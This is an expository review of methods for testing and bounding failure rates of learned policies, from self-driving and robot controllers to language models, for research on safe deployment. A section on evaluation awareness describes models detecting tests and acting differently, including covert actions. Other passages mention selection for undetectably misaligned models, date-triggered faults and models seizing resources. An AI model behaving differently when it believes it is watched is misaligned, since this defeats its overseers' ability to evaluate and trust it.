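The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose a team makes 1,000 test drives, 50 on each of 20 randomly chosen roads, and the car has a fault that shows on 5% of roads, such as those with a tunnel entrance. The chance that none of the 20 roads triggers the fault is 0.95^20, or 36%, and in that case more drives on the same roads won't reveal it. If each of the 1,000 drives used a different, randomly chosen road, the team would almost certainly find the fault.

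*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee for a fixed policy in this situation.

1. The team draws a number of tasks at random from those the policy might face. In the driving example, each road is a task.
2. It runs the policy many times on each task and calculates a lower bound on the policy's average performance there, such as its success rate.
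3. It counts the tasks whose lower bound reaches the required level.
4. A theorem turns this count into a minimum share of new tasks on which the policy will reach that level.

The theorem has to allow for two kinds of error. A task's lower bound may be too high because its runs happened to go well, and the sampled tasks may be easier than most. If the team knew the exact performance on every sampled task, and all of them reached the required level, only the second error would remain, and the zero-failure formula would apply with tasks in place of runs. With 200 tasks and 99% confidence, it would guarantee performance at the required level on at least 97.7% of new tasks.

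With Schnitzer and colleagues' experimental settings, allowing for wrong lower bounds reduces this to about 93%. One of their experiments, in which a simulated agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges, used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. So even 200,000 flawless runs would leave up to 7% of new tasks without a guarantee. To cover 99.99% of new tasks at 99% confidence, a team would need at least 46,000 different tasks.

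In each of four simulated environments, the guaranteed share of tasks was no higher than the share measured over 10 million runs. The guarantees held for simulated running and walking because the number of tasks needed doesn't depend on how complicated the machine is.

However, the guarantee concerns average performance on a task. A warehouse robot that succeeds in 99.9% of runs meets a requirement of 99%, even if it crushes someone's hand in the remaining 0.1%. Schnitzer and colleagues intend their guarantee for settings where occasional failures are tolerable. Where a single failure is unacceptable, they recommend a guarantee for the next run instead. That requires independent samples, so each task can contribute only one run.

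All of this assumes that the test tasks come from the same source as the deployment tasks. A company that tests on public roads near its office violates this assumption, because those roads are not a random sample of the roads its customers use.

### When deployment differs from the tests

More clean runs cannot make up for testing under conditions that differ from those in deployment. Suppose low sun, a wet road and a turning lorry coincide on one drive in 10,000 in summer, when the team tests the car, but on one in 200 in November. The car's failures in that situation will be 50 times as frequent in November as they were in testing.

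GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers who receive a trained controller from a supplier and can't inspect it. The buyer sends the controller observations and receives actions. A run counts as a failure if the controller misses its goal or if its safety violations total more than a set limit. Both conditions are needed because a controller can avoid violations by ending its runs early, or reach its goal by ignoring safety.

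Researchers tested four controllers on each of three simulated tasks, running each controller 10,000 times under each test condition. A controller passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. The researchers set the bounds so that all those in a series of tests would hold together with 90% confidence. Without any disturbance, only two of the 12 controllers passed. One controller for a four-legged robot failed its task in 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of runs and still didn't pass, because its upper bound was 5.1%.

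The researchers then added noise. One controller, which had to steer a simple robot to a target, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. Random errors in the robot's movements hardly changed this rate, but moderate errors in its sensor readings raised it to 39%, and errors twice as large raised it to 67%. The 10,000 runs without sensor errors had measured the failure rate precisely, but only for perfect sensors, which a real robot might never have.

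The result also depends on how the buyer defines a failure. For the controller that passed on the four-legged robot, the researchers averaged the upper bound over nine levels of small, deliberately harmful disturbance. The average was 3% with a safety budget of 100, 38% with a budget of 50, and 80% with a budget of 25, which was also the cost limit in training.

CORE-RL makes the tested conditions explicit, so a buyer knows where the certificate applies. But GS and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where a program can restart every run from a fresh random state. The certificate also covers only disturbances that somebody thought of. A 5% failure rate is too high for most dangerous machines, and the table above shows how quickly the number of runs needed grows if the buyer requires a lower rate.

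### When the model recognises the test

A robot arm will usually behave the same in a test as in a factory if the two scenes look the same to its cameras, but a language model may detect small signs that a situation is artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

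Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and behaves well in all of them, but fails in the other 10% as often as it would in deployment. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean runs are evidence about deployment, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about deployment. The team usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

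There is evidence that models' internal activity differs between test and deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier had a better than 70% chance of rating a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

However, a model can have this information without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance. It also cites work by Knecht and others in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a result in which models could take fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and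 interventions that removed this reasoning could increase such actions.

These results may be compatible because they concern different models and different signs of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Developers can check for part of the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during tests with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for the language model Beam, except in one set of tests that tried to break its safeguards. Beam's developers point out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate doesn't prove that the tests are realistic.

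### Does a correction remove the cause?

When a test run fails, the team can collect the expert's correction, retrain the policy and run the same test again. If the policy now passes, it can handle that case, but the team still doesn't know what the policy has learnt.

Suppose a car failed to slow for a cyclist at a junction in low sun, but slows after retraining. It may have learnt to recognise cyclists against the glare. But if every correction came from the same junction, it may have learnt only to slow down there. It would pass the original test either way, but tests at other junctions can show which it has learnt. If a car that has memorised the junction slows for 60% of cyclists elsewhere, it has a 0.6% chance of passing ten such tests in a row.

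Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* applies this distinction to advanced language models. The plan is to check a model with many largely independent methods, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour, inspecting the model's internal activity and monitoring it after release. When one of these methods produces a warning sign, the developers look for the cause before they retrain. They might read the training logs, test earlier versions of the model or run small experiments. They then go back as far in training as necessary and change whatever caused the problem, instead of "simply masking the first symptoms".

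The cause of unsafe behaviour may be a badly designed reward or a batch of wrong labels. In interactive imitation learning, it may be the expert, such as a driver who passes cyclists too closely. A few corrections at one junction leave that driver's other examples in the dataset, so the team would have to find and relabel those too.

The essay acknowledges that repeating this process has a drawback. Every time developers reject a model that fails the tests and keep one that passes, they select for models that pass, whether or not those models are safe.

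For example, suppose that 1% of training attempts produce a model with a fault that the tests can't detect. If 20% of attempts produce a sound model, the developers will need about five attempts on average to get one that passes, and about one passing model in 21 will be faulty. If only 1% of attempts produce a sound model, they will need about 50 attempts, and half of the passing models will be faulty. A model that passes only after many failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes early. The risk is greater if the developers adjust training to pass the tests, because this can make undetectable faults more common.

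The tests lose their value faster when they are few and similar. Anthropic suggests that with many excellent and varied tests, developers might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. These numbers are judgements and have not been measured. The essay also recommends checking the tests by deliberately building a misaligned model that is as likely as possible to pass them. If the model passes, the tests are inadequate, but if it fails, that is only indirect evidence that they work, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

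A team can protect some of its evidence by setting aside tests that nobody uses to train, correct or choose a policy. These held-out tests should differ from the training cases in the ways that deployment will, for example in their roads, drivers and weather. Once the team acts on a test's result, such as by correcting the policy after a failure, that test is no longer held out and the team needs a new one to replace it.

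The corrected policy is also a new policy, so the count of clean runs starts again from zero. For a failure rate of 0.0001, that means about 30,000 more clean runs after every correction. Few teams can do that many runs outside a fast simulator, which is a strong reason to search for rare failures deliberately.

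## Can rare failures be searched for instead of waited for?

Almost all ordinary test runs of a well-trained policy are uneventful, so engineers can search for failures by choosing starting conditions, disturbances or inputs that tend to cause trouble. They run the policy under those conditions and ask the expert for the right action in the states it reaches. If a lorry turns in low sun on a wet road once in 10,000 ordinary drives, the team needs about a million drives to see it 100 times, but only 100 runs in a simulator that sets up the scene each time.

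The expert's labels from such runs can go straight into the training data. But the number of failures doesn't show how often the car will fail in ordinary use, because the search is designed to make failures more common.

### From a biased search to an ordinary failure rate

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for this by weighting each failure by how common its conditions are in ordinary use, divided by how common they are in the search. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

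Suppose the lorry setting makes up 0.01% of ordinary drives but 50% of the test drives. Each lorry drive has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and every other drive has a weight of about 2. In 1,000 test drives, the car fails in 100 of the 500 lorry drives and in none of the others. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 ordinary drives. Random testing would need 50,000 drives on average to produce one failure.

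The team can also reuse the results when conditions change. If the setting is 50 times as common in November, its weight rises to 0.01 and the same test drives give an estimate of one failure in 1,000 drives.

But suppose the simulator has no snow. In ordinary use one drive in 1,000 has snow, and the car fails in 10% of those. This adds 0.0001 to the failure rate, so the true rate is 0.00012, six times the estimate. More simulated drives would not reveal the error, because none of them would have snow.

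A search that rarely reaches snow is hardly better. If one test drive in 100,000 has snow, a failure in snow has a weight of 100. About 999 out of 1,000 such tests would contain no failure in snow, so their estimates would be too low. The remaining test would give an estimate of about 0.1, more than 800 times the true rate. The estimates would be correct on average, but a team runs only one test.

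### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

A search needs some idea of where failure is likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study of this problem, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples. One simulated humanoid, trained for 300,000 runs, fell only once in 110,000 runs. Earlier versions of the agent from its training had fallen much more often, so the predictor learnt from their runs.

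This works if weak and strong versions of the agent have trouble with the same starting conditions. The predictor can greatly overestimate how often the final agent fails and still be useful, as long as it ranks the starting conditions correctly by risk. To find a failure, the program drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the average number of runs this took for the median of five agents.

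| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

They also used the predictor with importance sampling to estimate failure rates. The best sampling scheme tests each condition in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its risk. If two equally common bends have risks of 4% and 1%, it tests the first twice as often. For 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate, this method needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of about 510,000. These savings, of 14 and 34 times, are much smaller than those in the table because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

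Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, but a team with a physical robot can't check its estimates this way.

An interactive training loop produces the same kind of data with little extra work, because its early policies fail often. If the team records the starting conditions and outcome of every run, a predictor trained on rounds 1 to 9 can identify starting conditions from which the round 10 policy is likely to fail. The expert can then correct the policy in runs that start from them.

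However, successive policies may fail in different ways. In the lane-keeping example, the first policy never reached the long left-hand bend, so its runs contained no sign that a later policy would overcorrect there. Corrections also target the failures already seen, and those that remain may be of a different kind. For example, when Uesato and colleagues reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, one of the five humanoids passed all of them but still fell from other starting positions. Their agents learnt by reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear how well such a predictor would work in an interactive loop, where takeovers also hide whether the policy would have failed in some runs.

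### Testing at the boundary between success and failure

Another approach concentrates tests on conditions where the outcome is uncertain. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested a scripted pick-and-place controller in simulation while varying up to eight parameters, such as an object's mass, friction and shape. The first stage spread 20,000 runs evenly over the possible conditions, half with each of two robot arms. For one arm, the Franka Panda, the program then found the range of each parameter in which 30% to 70% of runs succeeded. It placed another 10,000 runs where those ranges overlapped.

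A simple statistical model then predicted failure from the conditions. It rated a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 75.4% of the time with the first stage alone and 78.0% with both. It is unclear how much of this small gain came from choosing the conditions well. The paper gives the same 75.4% for an even search with twice as many runs, but doesn't report a separate experiment for it. Only 31.1% of the second-stage runs fell in the uncertain zone, below the roughly 40% Kim expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

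The fitted boundary can still be useful to an operator. According to the formula, a 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43 for an even chance of success, and a 1-kilogram object needs about 0.82. (The text of the paper gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.)

The Franka arm failed in two thirds of the evenly spread runs, so these failures were common. The method is less suited to rare failures because it looks at one parameter at a time. If a robot fails only when mass, friction and size are each in one particular tenth of their range, it fails in one run in 1,000. Within the critical tenth for mass, the robot still succeeds 99% of the time, so the program would not mark that tenth as uncertain.

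Results may also not carry over from one simulator to another. Kim trained a vision-language-action model that succeeded in 97.65% of runs in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in another. The scripted controller passed all 68, so the tasks were feasible. The model's failures could still be due to a mistake in how the second simulator passed images to it or carried out its commands.

### Pushing the robot towards danger during demonstrations

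A search can also disturb a run already under way. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) pushes the robot towards danger while the expert demonstrates the task. At every step, a program adds a disturbance to the expert's command, but the dataset stores the state with the expert's original command. The disturbance imitates mistakes that the learner might make later, so the learner sees how the expert recovers from them.

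To compute the disturbance, the engineers first define which states count as failures, such as any position inside an obstacle. The program then calculates a safety value for every state. This is the smallest margin from failure the robot will have from then on if it steers away as well as it can against the worst possible disturbance. If the value is zero or less, that disturbance can force a failure. At each step, the program applies the disturbance that lowers the safety value fastest.

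This calculation needs a model of the robot's dynamics, i.e. of how each command changes its position and heading. One of the simulated robots drives at 1 metre per second and can turn at most 1 radian per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1 metre. If it is heading straight for a long wall half a metre away, it will hit the wall whatever it does. If a disturbance cancels 60% of its steering, its tightest turn has a radius of 2.5 metres, so it has to start turning much earlier. The robot's distance from the wall is therefore not enough to determine whether it can avoid a collision.

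For this robot, the calculation covered a grid of about a million states and took 17 seconds. Such grids quickly become too large with more state variables, so the researchers used a neural network to approximate the safety value for a quadrotor. They also varied the disturbance limit at random from step to step, because constant disturbance at full strength could bring the expert too close to failure.

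In simulation, stronger disturbances produced safer policies. Raising the largest disturbance from 20% to 60% of the steering range cut the robot's collision rate from 19% to 7%. An aircraft using a camera to steer along a runway left it in 66% of runs with the weakest disturbance, 63% with a stronger one and 11% with the strongest, though with the strongest it kept less closely to the centre line in its safe runs. Ordinary random noise did not make the policies safer. Combining the disturbances with DAgger produced policies that were safer than those from DAgger alone and performed the task better than those from SAFE-GIL alone.

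The researchers also had a person fly a small real quadrotor between obstacles, then tested each trained policy five times in each of four layouts. The cloned policy collided in 11 of its 20 flights, with rates of 20%, 60%, 60% and 80% in the four layouts, while the SAFE-GIL policy never collided. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but 20 flights without a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate of 10%.

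The quadrotor model was approximate because it assumed the machine responded to commands without delay. It was accurate enough for choosing disturbances, but when a backup controller used it to keep the cloned policy safe in flight, the quadrotor still collided 40% of the time in one layout.

SAFE-GIL searches only for failures that the engineers have defined. The expert must also be able to recover from the disturbances, because if one is too strong, the demonstration itself may end in a crash.

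### Predicting failures from edited images

Robot tests under unusual conditions take time to set up, and some are dangerous. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict the results of such tests without running them. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. The paper's program, RoboART, uses an image generator to edit camera images from ordinary runs, for example to add a person beside the table or change the lighting. It then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from those of ordinary images. Runtime failure detectors often use similar distance scores.

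The program uses these distances to predict a success rate. The policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs, so the program sets a threshold that about 35% of ordinary images exceed. If 90% of the images edited to show a different table height exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The researchers checked the predictions for two policies under 12 conditions, using more than 500 trials on a real robot. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The program correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would harm the first policy much more than a person standing nearby would. The new height reduced that policy's success rate to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

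The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst. After retraining, its success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions, and two to five times as high under other lighting and background colours. They didn't compare this with adding the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so the benefit of using predictions to choose the conditions is uncertain.

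People chose the 12 conditions, so the method can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test. It also misses anything the camera can't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. With average errors of 10 to 19 points, it can find conditions where a policy often fails but can't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

A learned simulator also lets a person judge dangerous behaviour before any machine has tried it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It first trains a simulator on recorded runs. It then makes up runs for the person to judge and uses the answers to label every step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from these labels, and the agent plans its actions to maximise the predicted reward.

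The program makes up four kinds of run:

- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs with a high predicted reward, which show whether the model approves of something bad
- runs with a low predicted reward, which show whether it recognises danger
- runs unlike any the person has judged before.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. The reward model learnt to recognise all the unsafe states without the robot entering the trap during that learning, and the final agent never entered it either. Agents trained on judgements of real runs failed 75% of the time because those runs rarely went near the trap.

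The users in all these experiments were programs that labelled states correctly but did not supply the right action. A team could ask an expert for actions in the same made-up states, which would be closer to interactive imitation, but the experiments didn't test this.

The method also depends on the learned simulator. For each query, the program maximises

J + λ log p,

where J measures how useful the run would be as a query, p is how likely the run is according to the simulator, and λ sets the importance of realism. In the trap test, the program ignored realism and could place the robot anywhere on the map. This is easy when a state consists of two coordinates. In a car-racing game with images, the method worked best when every run had to be possible according to the simulator, partly because unrealistic images can be hard for people to judge.

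If the simulator's training data contain no lorries in low sun, it probably can't produce realistic examples of them. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, a person may approve a run that would end in a crash in reality. Reddy and colleagues collected training data mostly through random exploration, which may also enter unsafe states, though they suggest that safe demonstrations and records of past failures could replace it.

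### Extrapolating from a small test of a language model

A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the next time. A test that samples one reply per request would probably miss this. The chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour is called its elicitation probability, which here would be 0.001. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures at a much larger scale than the test.

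Many small probabilities can add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 95%. The highest probabilities matter most, and they tend to rise predictably as the number of requests grows. On average, one request in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n). When n is large, −log Q(n) falls by roughly the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

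For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, it reaches 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have roughly a one in 60 chance of producing the behaviour, even though a test of 1,000 requests with one reply each would almost certainly have found nothing.

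The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

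The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

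In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. They also predicted fairly accurately whether a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, but such answers may not reflect what the model would do as an agent.

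The requests with the highest elicitation probabilities are good candidates for a teacher's correction in interactive training, even if the learner hasn't yet given a harmful reply to any of them. Jones and colleagues didn't test this use.

The deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and both drew their requests from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail. The forecast also assumes that the worst requests are more extreme versions of those in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a message mentions a particular date, and no test request mentions it, the ten highest probabilities contain no information about that fault.

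### When a search finds nothing

A failure found in a search proves that the system can fail under those conditions, at least in the simulator, but the failure may still be too rare to matter. Jones and colleagues note that a program optimising for bad behaviour can find cases that would never come up in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input.

How much can be learned from a search that finds no failures depends on how many of the possible conditions it covered. For the Franka arm in ROBOGATE, dividing each of the five continuous parameters into ten intervals gives 100,000 combinations. Including the six possible numbers of obstacles, four shapes and eight placements raises the total to 19.2 million. The first 10,000 runs could test at most 0.05% of these. Those runs can reveal failures that occur over wide ranges of conditions, but would probably miss a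 fault confined to a few combinations.

A team can reduce this risk by including ordinary runs in every search. If half of the runs use ordinary conditions, every condition occurs at least half as often as in normal use, so no failure has a weight above 2. But the ordinary runs are still the only evidence about situations the search doesn't cover. In the lorry example, the 1,000 test drives give a good estimate of how often the car fails in front of lorries. For all other situations, they provide only 500 clean drives, which are too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.5%.

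## Can any version of the method guarantee that catastrophe is avoided?

Tests and searches can provide evidence about a policy, but they don't prove that it will avoid catastrophe. Several research groups have tried to design methods that come with such a proof. The proofs are sound, but each rests on assumptions that few real systems meet, and most show only that the learner will be about as safe as its expert.

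### When good average behaviour is enough

Some systems don't need a proof of this kind. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model is important. For example, if tastes change and a program that recommends films makes poor suggestions for a day, its developers can retrain it before it does any real harm.

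The formal version resembles the earlier bounds. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the final outcome if an ideal model makes all later decisions. This is almost the same quantity as u, the cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from any one of them. The goal is that, over T decisions, the model falls short of an ideal model by a total of at most order

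ρk√T.

Suppose a bad recommendation does at most 1 unit of harm and k is 100. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit falls to 0.01 per decision. But if a single decision can do a million units of harm, the limit over the first million decisions is 100,000 units per decision, which is too high to be useful.

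DAgger's guarantee about average loss suits the low-stakes setting well, because repeated retraining removes the frequent errors and the rare ones do little damage. (For neural networks this remains an expectation, since the proofs require a convex loss.)

The definition isolates one part of the alignment problem, without implying that stakes are low in the real world. When stakes are low, developers can train on the decisions that come up, so the main remaining difficulty is choosing what to train the model to do. Preventing a sudden disaster in an unfamiliar situation is a separate problem. The low-stakes setting excludes, for example, any model that could corrupt its own training or seize resources before the developers had time to retrain it. It doesn't rule out all serious harm, because thousands of small decisions that nobody understands can also make things worse.

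A car approaching a cyclist is clearly outside this setting. The remaining approaches are meant for cases like that.

### Acting only as far as the plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that cannot be reset, whereas DAgger relies on engineers being able to put the car back at the start after every run. The learner has a single continuous run with no separate training phase, and it can hand any decision to the expert.

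The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the expert. Each model assigns a probability to every action in the current situation, and each has a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the expert chooses an action, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner's own actions don't change the weights.

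At every step the learner ranks the models by weight and keeps a set of plausible ones. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The learner's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner queries the expert with the remaining probability.

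Suppose a car is approaching a junction and two models are in the set.

| | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model A of the expert | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B of the expert | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learner acts by itself | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The learner brakes with probability 0.6, continues with probability 0.1, and queries the expert with the remaining 0.3. If the two models were equally plausible and the expert brakes, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. With α at 0.01, model B leaves the set after the expert brakes at 12 such queries in a row. From then on, the learner follows A and stops querying in this situation.

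If A is correct, the expert would continue 10% of the time. The learner continues by itself with probability 0.1. It queries the expert with probability 0.3, and the expert then continues 10% of the time, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the car continues 13% of the time. In general, if the correct model is in the set and the query probability is q, any action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be if the expert were in control, so an action that the expert never takes has zero probability. But small excesses can add up over thousands of steps, so the proof also has to show that queries become rarer.

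### What the theorem promises

Theorem 5 of the paper limits how likely a bad event can become when the learner replaces the expert. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if the expert acts throughout. Let w be the correct model's weight at the start and N the number of possible actions, and define

s = N(24/w + 12)/α³.

With the learner in place, the probability that the bad event happens and the correct model stays in the set throughout is at most

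t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

This limit approaches zero as p does. The correct model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, so the total probability of the bad event is at most this limit plus α/w.

The limit falls very slowly as p shrinks, however, because it depends on the logarithm of p. In the junction example, w is 0.5, α is 0.01 and N is 2, which makes s 120 million. Over 1,000 steps, the limit then drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^−21,000, so the theorem gives no useful limit for an expert who crashes once in a million trips. It still shows that a learner can, in principle, keep very unlikely events unlikely from its first step onwards. The result doesn't rely on restarts and, unlike the earlier guarantees, doesn't assume a cap on how bad the event is.

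Another theorem in the paper shows that if we cube the query probability at each step and add up the cubes over the learner's whole life, the expected total is at most s. Queries therefore become rarer, but they never have to stop. In the junction example, this bound would still allow a query at every one of the first 120 million steps.

A toy test went far better than these limits suggest. The expert worked for a travel agency with three fussy clients and chose four yes-or-no features for each restaurant recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A model of the expert consisted of 12 probabilities, one for each pairing of client and feature, each equal to 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client would quit if the recommendations became clearly inconsistent with their tastes, so a client who always wanted a Michelin star would quit the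 first time one was missing.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10^−14, the learner queried the expert an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Nobody wanted a recommendation on most steps, so the queries covered about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations per run. The learner was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The models remaining in its set gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it chose that combination with the lowest of these, 0.11. The test provides little evidence about rare losses, because 20 runs without a loss can rule out only a loss rate above about 14% per run.

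### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem requires the list of models to include the true expert. The travel agency example met this requirement because the researchers built the expert from the same 12 probabilities. A real driver gets tired, has habits and reacts to things that no programmer thought to include. If none of the models contains the driver's habit of slowing near schools at 3 p.m., the plausible models may all predict driving at full speed, in which case the learner won't query the driver. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings and hope that others will relax it.

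One way to include almost any expert is to list every computer program that runs fast enough and give shorter programs more weight. The correct model then starts with a tiny weight, which would be around 10^−301 for a program of 1,000 bits (about two lines of text). Since α has to be smaller still, s would exceed 10^1,200. Watching the expert before the learner starts can raise the weight quickly, but only if the wrong models soon mispredict what the expert does.

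The computation is also a problem, because a program can keep track of half a million small models but not of every possible setting of a network with billions of weights. A team could approximate the list with ten trained copies of a network and take the lowest probability that any copy gives. The proof wouldn't cover this approximation, and the copies could all be wrong about the same cases, as the members of any ensemble can.

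The expert has to be available forever and answer in time. That is reasonable for restaurant recommendations by email, but a car at motorway speed can't wait ten seconds for an answer. The theorem also assumes that the world reacts the same way whoever chooses the action. If pedestrians step out less readily when they see a person at the wheel, the same braking decisions may lead to different results.

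### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what the learner should maximise and don't use a list of weighted models. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's score is the product of these chances over all T steps, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

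Two cars can have the same average chance of avoiding catastrophe per decision but very different chances of avoiding it over a whole run. Suppose one car has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 decisions, while another is safe at 999 decisions and certain to crash at the remaining one. Both average 0.999, but the first car gets through the run 37% of the time and the second never does.

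The learner's regret is the expert's product minus its own. The researchers want both the total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as T grows. In ordinary online learning, only the average regret per step has to approach zero. The learner never sees the chances themselves, because in reality one finds out only whether a catastrophe happened. It can learn only from what the expert does when queried.

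This works only if an answer in one situation is of some use in another. Under the assumption of local generalisation, if two situations are a distance d apart, using the expert's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. Suppose the expert braked when a lorry was 20 metres ahead, and L is 0.001 per metre. Copying that action at 22 metres then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

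### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Local generalisation alone does not guarantee that catastrophe is avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are tasks on which the expert is perfectly safe and the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

In rough outline, the construction represents situations as points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, but the learner can't infer which one from what it knows about other sections. With L equal to 1, the loss from the wrong action is at most 0.00005 in the middle of a section and zero at its edges, so the average loss is 0.000025.

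Over a million steps, a learner that makes 1,000 queries can cover at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It will be wrong about 450,000 times. Each mistake has only a 0.000025 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−450,000 × 0.000025), or one in 77,000. The result holds even if the learner knows L and every future situation in advance.

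### When asking for help does work

The task above is hopeless because the expert's behaviour has 10,000 unrelated parts, and the proof lets that number grow with the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the expert's policy comes from a known, learnable class of policies. Roughly, this means that a limited number of the expert's answers must be enough to determine most of what the expert would do elsewhere.

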